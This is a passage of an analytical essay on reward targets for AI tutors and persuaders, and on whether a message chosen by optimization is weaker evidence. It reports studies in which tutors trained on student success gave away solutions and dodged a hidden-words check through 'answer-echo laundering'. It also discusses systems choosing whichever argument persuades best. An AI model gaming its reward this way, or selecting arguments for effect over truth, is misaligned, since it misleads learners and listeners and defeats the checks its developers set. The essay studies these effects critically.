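The judges were copies of a third language model, which checked whether the tutor had given away the answer and whether it had been helpful. The weight λ is the amount subtracted from the reward when the judges object. If λ is 0.5, a tutor that gives away the answer and whose student gets every attempt right earns 0.5, the same as a tutor that teaches acceptably and whose student gets half of them right. If λ is 1.5, a tutor that gives away the answer earns −0.5 at best, which is less than it would earn for an acceptable conversation from which the student learns nothing.

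| Training | Gain in share of correct attempts, in points | Conversations that gave away the solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 (student's success only) | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |

Rewarding only success tripled the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution. The penalty nearly eliminated this, but the student's gain fell from 36.2 to 21.2 points. The fall is hard to interpret because a student can copy an answer that appears in the conversation, so some of the lost gain was presumably copying rather than learning. The results also do not change steadily as λ rises. The tutor with a λ of 1.25 did better on both measures than the one with a λ of 1.0, so small differences between rows may be chance.

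This test was easy to cheat and clearly did not measure understanding. The natural fix is to test the student on a problem they have not seen.

### A new problem with the tutor's words hidden

In October 2026, Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, reported a much stricter version. They prepared 8,671 pairs of problems that have the same method of solution but different numbers or a different story. "What is the sum of the prime factors of 85,085?", for example, goes with the same question about 34,034. Training then works like this:

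1. The simulated student, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attempts the second problem 16 times without help, which gives a baseline.
2. The tutor and the student discuss the first problem.
3. A program replaces everything the tutor said with the word "hidden" and keeps what the student wrote.
4. The student attempts the second problem 16 times with only this record in view.

The reward is the student's improvement divided by the greatest improvement possible, so a rise from 25 to 50 percent correct gives a reward of one third. A judge model also checks that everything the tutor said was correct and that the tutor did not hand over the solution. A conversation that fails either check gets a reward of −0.2, however much the student improved.

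To test whether the second gate is needed, Macina and colleagues retrained their smallest tutor, with 4 billion parameters, leaving out one part of the design at a time. The new problem and the hidden words might make the gate unnecessary, since an answer to the first problem doesn't help with the new one.

| Version of the tutor | Gain on the unseen problem | Conversations that handed over the solution | Factual accuracy, from 1 to 5 |
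|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 0.25 | 31% | 4.19 |
| Without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 3.43 |
| Tested on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 3.30 |

The gains are too close to tell apart. Without the gates, the tutor gave away the solution twice as often and made more mistakes, yet its reward for the student's learning hardly changed. (The figures for a fourth version, which left the tutor's words visible, are unreliable because many replies were empty and many conversations were cut short.) Macina and colleagues conclude that giving away the solution no longer raised the reward but did not lower it either, and that training does not remove a habit that is not penalized. This is a practical example of the tie between B and C, where several methods earn the same score.

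This is partly because hiding the tutor's words does not hide what the student copied from them. During development, the researchers saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, so the answer remained in the student's messages. They call this "answer-echo laundering". The score was also insensitive in general. Two tutors that gave away solutions in 83 and 93 percent of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, which suggests that much of the student's improvement came from its own attempts.

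It is unclear how much this would matter with people. A language model can reuse every word in its record, whereas people forget much of what others tell them and tend to remember better what they worked out themselves. A tutor that hands over the solution might well score lower if human students were tested after a delay. The study also used one training run per version and one size of tutor, so it shows that a learning score can be unaffected by the teaching method, but not how often this happens.

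The percentage of solutions that a model is reported to give away depends heavily on which study measured it. Before any training for tutoring, the 7-billion-parameter model that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues started from gave away 29.3 percent of solutions by their count and 92.9 percent by the later study's count. Comparisons within each study are therefore more informative than comparisons between the two.

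There is some evidence on the other side. Macina and colleagues also trained a 27-billion-parameter tutor with the full design and compared its behavior with the original model's. Requests for the student to justify an answer rose from 9.0 to 21.8 percent of the tutor's moves, and guiding questions rose from 23.2 to 41.4 percent. Neither behavior was part of the reward. A defender of epistemic targets would hope for this result, since a student who writes down a justification has something to use on the next problem. But the gates discouraged explaining and supplying answers, so the tutor had to do something else, and its instructions during training already said that students should do the thinking and put things in their own words. We cannot tell how much of the change came from the target, because there is no version of this larger tutor trained without gates to compare it with.

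A less welcome effect of the reward was that the tutor stopped asking the student to work independently, probably because the benefit of doing so comes over several problems and each conversation covered only one. The design also penalizes long replies. If every reply ran to 300 tokens, twice the allowance, the tutor would get only half the credit for the student's improvement. The tie-breaker that favored the one-line falsehood over the explanation is thus a standard part of a real system.

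### Better tests and limits on means

A test on a second bridge corresponds to the unseen problem, and it does separate B from C. But another message would pass the same test. Suppose message F tells the listener to square any ratio an inspector gives her before she thinks about it. If her β is 0.5, squaring exactly cancels her underreaction, so she will judge the second bridge and every later one correctly without any idea why the rule works. A student can likewise learn a procedure for adding up prime factors and use it on 34,034 without understanding it.

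Message F is honest and useful, and many people would be glad to have it, but it gives no reason to believe anything about bridges. To distinguish listeners who have only heard the message from those who understand, the developer would have to ask them to explain their judgments and have someone grade the explanations. The target would then be much closer to understanding as philosophers describe it, but it would depend on a judge, who might give credit for a fluent explanation that the system had taught the listener to recite.

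With more demanding tests, limits on means also conflict less with the target. In the 2025 study, giving away the answer raised the student's score, so the penalty for doing so worked against the rest of the reward, and the developers had to balance the two. In the 2026 study, the test had removed most of that advantage. The gates halved the number of conversations in which the tutor gave away the answer, with no measurable loss in the student's gain, and the same settings worked for tutors of four different sizes. An epistemic target and a limit on means can therefore support each other. By contrast, the simulated prosecutors, which were rewarded for a juror's belief in guilt, lost much of their persuasiveness when Wei and colleagues penalized forbidden strategies.

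Even with the gates, the small tutor handed over the solution in 31 percent of conversations. The gates also did not require the tutor to give reasons. A tutor fails the second gate if it states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has tried anything, or lays out the whole path to the solution. A full proof fails along with a bare answer, so the percentages do not measure how often the tutors gave answers without reasons. Message C would fail too, because it explains every step and arrives at 40 out of 50. That rule may suit a mathematics lesson, where the student is supposed to find the method, but it would be strange to apply it to a resident who has asked whether a bridge is safe. Scoring the listener's beliefs cannot settle which means suit which listener, so someone has to decide that separately.

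## Whether it matters how a message was chosen if the words are the same

Suppose two residents receive message C, the honest explanation of the crack, in the same words. Ruth gets it from an engineer who wrote down the reasoning that had convinced her. Omar gets it from a system that wrote forty drafts and sent the one that scored best with simulated listeners. Both residents follow the explanation and end at 0.80.

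One could say that nothing important differs, because Ruth and Omar now have the same reasons. An objector will say that Omar is worse off, because his sender would have sent him a bad argument if one had worked better. The same words may also be weaker evidence for Omar than for Ruth, whether or not anyone has wronged him.

### The same words and the same reasons

Cracks of this kind are four times as common on bridges that need repair, whoever mentions the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and rationality, defends a general version of this thought in *Argument Screens Off Authority*. If a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks, it is reasonable to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good technical cases, and the references check out, the geologist has at best a minor advantage left. The argument *screens off* the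 speaker, which means that:

P(claim is true | argument, speaker) = P(claim is true | argument)

If the argument also screens off the way the sender chose it, Ruth and Omar should be equally confident.

Yudkowsky adds that the listener must know enough to judge the argument, and that even then the speaker still matters a little. A better-informed speaker is more likely to know of any counterevidence, and the listener cannot fill a gap in the speaker's knowledge by studying the evidence the speaker did consider. Omar has more reason than Ruth to worry about missing counterevidence, since training can teach a system to omit whatever lowers its score.

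Both residents also take parts of Message C on trust, because neither can check that the inspector found the crack or that the figures of 40 and 10 come from real bridges. Richard Moran argues in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005) that a speaker who tells us something not only supplies evidence but also gives us her word and takes responsibility for its truth. The engineer does this for Ruth, but it is unclear who does it for Omar, unless the developer or the city stands behind what the system sends. The view that nothing differs is therefore right about the step from the figures to the conclusion, which both residents can work through, but not about the figures.

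### What the system would have sent instead

The objector complains about messages that nobody sent, and it is not obvious how those could make the one Omar received wrongful. Kant's *Groundwork* (1785) describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price, even a child, because honesty is good for business. Kant denies that this honesty has moral worth, but the shopkeeper has not cheated the child. T. M. Scanlon argues in *Moral Dimensions* (2008) that a person's reasons for acting usually affect what the act means to others rather than whether it is permissible. On that view, Omar may think less of his sender and trust it less next time, but he has no grounds for saying it wronged him.

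Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) offers the objector more support. Pettit argues that some goods depend on what people would do in other circumstances as well as on what they actually do. Someone who helps you only while it is convenient is not your friend, and a slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could interfere at any time. If being reasoned with is a good of this type, Omar lacks it even though he received good reasons. The comparison is imperfect because the master has power over the slave however the slave thinks or behaves, while the system's power over Omar depends on how easily a bad argument would have moved him.

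Klenk (2023) accepts a similar point in *Algorithmic Transparency and Manipulation*. He adopts a narrow reading of his account, on which only the influencer's motives decide whether an influence is manipulative. An honest attempt to reveal reasons is therefore not manipulation even if it fails. He then imagines perfectly rational beings who always recognize reasons. Manipulating them would still be possible, but it would matter much less because it would have no discernible effect on them. So even if the system manipulates Omar, this may matter little if he is good at spotting bad arguments.

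The engineer might also have sent a bad argument if she had mistaken it for a good one, and she may have written partly to impress her employer. Klenk tentatively suggests that revealing reasons need not be the influencer's only or main motive, provided that the influencer would have chosen the same means across a range of circumstances. The complaint then depends on how wide that range is, and the objective affects its width.

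A system optimizing for belief shift would have dropped the explanation for any message that moved Omar further. A system optimizing for accuracy would not have chosen the frightening anecdote (D) over the explanation, but it could still have chosen the exaggerated ratio (B). The accuracy target therefore reduces the number of cases in which the system would have dropped the explanation, but does not eliminate them.

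A perfect measure of understanding would make the claim false for any bad argument sent by itself, because no such argument could have given Omar that understanding. An imperfect test, or a gate whose judge misses some bad drafts, can at most make the claim true less often.

A developer can measure how often the counterfactual is true by adding bad arguments to the batch and counting how often the system picks one for listeners with different weaknesses. If training has already built the selection into the model, there is no batch when it writes to Omar, and the developer would have to run the experiment during training. Klenk similarly suggests judging an influencer's motives by which of the available means they chose. The experiment would show how far Omar's good treatment depended on luck, but not whether Pettit or Scanlon is right about how much that matters.

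### Evidence from a selected argument

In Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line*, one of two boxes contains a diamond, and signs such as a blue stamp hint at which. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more. Box B's owner pays more, so the arguer writes "therefore, box B contains the diamond" at the bottom of a page and fills the space above with every sign that favors B. A curious inquirer lists all the signs first and then writes the conclusion they support. The two pages may read alike, but the arguer's conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. A belief-shift objective also sets the conclusion before the arguments are chosen.

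The signs on the arguer's page are real, however, and a listener has to do something with them. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, considers a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time, with both equally likely. Someone tosses it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses were heads. What the listener should conclude depends on how the speaker chose which tosses to report:

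| Speaker's method | What the report supports |
|---|---|
| Chose tosses 4, 6 and 9 before looking | 8 to 1 that the coin favors heads |
| Reports three heads, picked at random, whenever there are at least three | 1.4 to 1 that the coin favors heads |
| Reports every head | 16 to 1 that the coin favors tails |

Each row has the same true words. The listener learns that three tosses were heads and that a speaker with a particular method chose to say so.

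The same reasoning applies to whole arguments. Suppose an argument for a true claim looks convincing with probability 0.6, and an argument for a false claim with probability 0.3. If the sender offers one argument at random and it looks convincing, it favors the claim by 2 to 1. Now suppose the sender writes ten and sends the best. The listener sees a convincing argument unless all ten fail, so if the drafts are independent the ratio is:

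(1 − 0.4¹⁰) / (1 − 0.7¹⁰) = 0.9999 / 0.9718 = 1.03

A listener who starts from even odds should move to a probability of 0.67 after hearing a randomly chosen argument, but only to 0.51 after hearing the best of ten. A listener who hears the best of ten without knowing about the other nine drafts will still move to 0.67. Choosing the best of ten also raises the share of listeners who find the argument for a false claim convincing from 30 to 97 percent.

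The discount depends on the number of attempts, not on whether a machine made them. If Ruth's engineer tried three arguments in her head and wrote down the best, the ratio would be 1.4 to 1. Ten drafts from one language model may count as fewer than ten attempts, since they tend to resemble one another. Replying to "The Bottom Line", the blogger dkl9 points out in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023) that an arguer with ordinary resources cannot make a convincing case for many false claims. That is a fair correction for human arguers, but a system that can easily write thousands of drafts does not have ordinary resources.

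A weak argument from a strong selector can even be evidence against its conclusion. If all ten drafts fail to convince, the evidence against the claim is (0.7/0.4)¹⁰, or about 270 to 1. *Filtered data for a belief can rationally push you away from that belief* makes the same point with a statistical model in which each argument is a data point and the listener knows that some are missing. In a comment on his own essay, Yudkowsky says the listener's confidence should rise with each point the arguer makes, then drop sharply at "therefore", because the arguer has evidently run out of points.

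Selection does less damage if the sender argues only for what it judges to be true. Suppose its judgment is right 90 percent of the time. The ratio for the best of ten is then:

(0.9 × 0.9999) / (0.1 × 0.9718) ≈ 9.3

The sender's verdict without any argument would be worth 9 to 1 as evidence, which puts the listener's belief at 0.900. Adding the argument raises it only to 0.903. An accuracy target can therefore restore a message's value as evidence, because it trains the system to argue for true conclusions, but nearly all of that value comes from trust in the system's verdict. The argument is then worth little more as evidence than message E, the inspector's bare estimate, although it can still help the listener understand.

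These figures assume that an argument either convinces or does not. If listeners can tell good arguments from excellent ones, selection can increase what they learn. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) compares a random sample with the highest results from a larger batch, for an evaluator who knows about the selection. Suppose that arguments for true claims score one standard deviation higher on average, and the listener guesses from a single score whether the claim is true. If the scores follow a bell curve, she is right 69 percent of the time with a random argument and 81 percent with the best of ten. If they follow an exponential distribution, in which chance produces very high scores more often, selection lowers her accuracy from 82 to 69 percent.

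If the drafts' scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten varies less than a single draft, so a real difference in quality is easier to see. With exponential scores, the best of ten varies more. As the number of drafts grows without limit, the listener would learn the truth for certain in the bell-curve case but not in the exponential one. So nobody can say in advance that the best of forty drafts is worthless. A developer could find out by having the system argue for many claims already known to be true or false, then comparing how convincing its chosen arguments are for each group.

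### When checking the argument is enough

A listener who can check arguments is less likely to find one for a false claim convincing. The effect on the calculation is large:

| Chance that an argument for a false claim convinces her | One argument at random | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2 to 1 | 1.03 to 1 |
| 0.1 | 6 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 0.01 | 60 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 0.001 | 600 to 1 | 100 to 1 |

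In the bottom row, selection still makes the evidence six times weaker, but 100 to 1 leaves little doubt. If she never accepted an argument for a false claim, the number of drafts would not matter.

The kind of argument determines what she has to check, as a test for prime numbers shows. The Miller–Rabin test looks for *witnesses*, smaller numbers with a property that proves the number being tested is composite (not prime). According to *Proofs, Reliable Processes, and Justification in Mathematics* (2020), a prime has no witnesses, and for a composite number above 4, more than three quarters of the smaller numbers are witnesses. If someone picks ten smaller numbers at random, the chance that a composite number passes because none of them is a witness is less than one in a million.

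The number 2,047 is composite, but none of the ten numbers 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 is a witness to this, as a reader can confirm. If a random draw had produced those ten, they would be excellent evidence that 2,047 is prime. But a sender who wanted the reader to conclude that could have picked them because none of them is a witness. A reader who checked every calculation would still be misled, because the strength of the evidence depends on how the sender chose the numbers. The equation 23 × 89 = 2,047, by contrast, proves that the number is composite whatever the sender's motives.

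Easwaran's *Probabilistic proofs and transferability* uses this difference to defend mathematicians' reluctance to accept random tests as proofs. A proof is *transferable* if an expert can be convinced by going through its steps, without trusting its author. A list of numbers that passed the test is not transferable, because the reader must trust that the author chose them at random. She can avoid relying on that trust by drawing ten numbers herself.

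Omar can avoid the discount in the same two ways. The step from 40 out of 50 to 80 percent is transferable, but the claim that the bridge probably needs repair is not. Its probability depends on all the evidence, and the crack might be the one bad sign in an otherwise reassuring report. Omar needs to see the full inspection report to judge that claim, or at least to know that the sender did not choose which findings to mention.

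A listener who already knows a subject well also has less reason to discount a one-sided message. If Omar has followed the debate about the bridge for years, he has probably heard the best case on the other side, so the message doesn't suggest that he is missing other arguments. Hearing two opposed advocates helps for a similar reason. Yudkowsky thinks this works almost as well as hearing a curious inquirer when a question has only two possible answers, but less well when it has many sides. He also warns against using selection as an excuse to dismiss any unwelcome argument.

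Some listeners cannot check the arguments they hear. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls reading Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric history of the ancient world and finding it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. After reading several other cranks, whose equally convincing theories contradicted one another, he stopped weighing arguments about ancient history and deferred to professors. Arguments for false claims convince a reader in this position as often as arguments for true ones, so the ratio between the two rates is 1 to 1 no matter how many drafts the sender wrote.

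Huemer (2005), in *Is Critical Thinking Epistemically Responsible?*, argues that people who want true beliefs about controversial issues usually do better to accept expert conclusions, or to suspend judgment, than to weigh the evidence themselves. If he is right, many listeners lose little when a system selects which arguments to send them, because they should have been going by the sender's reliability anyway. But then the system is not really reasoning with them, even if every argument it sends is sound.

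### What disclosure would repair

To judge how strong his message is as evidence, Omar needs to know the system's target, how many drafts it wrote and how often its conclusions turn out to be right. If a note told him that the system argues for whatever its client wants and picks the best of ten drafts, the strength of the evidence in the earlier example would be 1.03 to 1. If the note told him that the system argues only for what it judges true and has been right in 90 percent of past cases, the strength would be 9.3 to 1. A note that read "This system aims to help you understand" would encourage the trust appropriate to the second case without giving the accuracy rate needed to justify it.

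Economists have shown that a skeptical audience can sometimes force a sender to disclose everything. In models by Grossman and by Milgrom, both published in 1981, buyers know that a seller has information and can prove it. They assume the worst about whatever the seller keeps back, so a seller whose information is slightly better than the worst gains by revealing it, and the same logic then applies to the next seller up. This process, called *unraveling*, requires listeners to know what the sender could have shown them. Omar can draw conclusions from the system's failure to include the city's full inspection report only if he knows the report exists.

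People may not discount evidence correctly even when they know that someone selected it. *Persuasion Bias in Science* describes an experimental game in which a researcher can manipulate a sample to win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved as the theory predicted, but the evaluators departed from it significantly, and the researchers always gained from being able to manipulate. In a study by Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues that Klenk cites, telling people that an advertisement was personalized did not significantly change their decisions. People can also discount too much. If Omar treated every selected message as nearly worthless, he would reject an explanation he could have checked for himself.

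Someone also has to choose how a disclosure is worded. Klenk imagines an organization deciding whether to explain its algorithm in a text or a video. The organization is manipulating users if it picks the video because it expects to win their favor, but not if it picks the video because people learn more from videos. A company could test forty accurate versions of its disclosure and publish the one that left users most trusting.

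Disclosure does less to answer the complaint that the system would have sent a bad argument if that had worked better, because this is still true after Omar is told. But it removes any pretense that the system was simply telling him what it had found persuasive, and it lets him decline the message, ask for the rejected drafts or request the best case on the other side. On Scanlon's view, that may be all he could reasonably ask. On Pettit's view, Omar would be better able to protect himself, but he would still depend on the system to send him good arguments, which it would do only if that served its objective.

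Researchers could test how much disclosure helps listeners judge evidence. They could send people the same arguments, half of them for false claims, with an accurate note about how the arguments were chosen, a vague note or none, and compare how well calibrated people's beliefs were afterward. They could also take people who had accepted a sound argument, later tell them how a system had chosen it, and ask whether they minded. Widespread resentment would show that people expect their sources to share reasons rather than select them for effect. It would not prove that people have a right to this, but it would be relevant evidence where norms of conversation rest on shared expectations.
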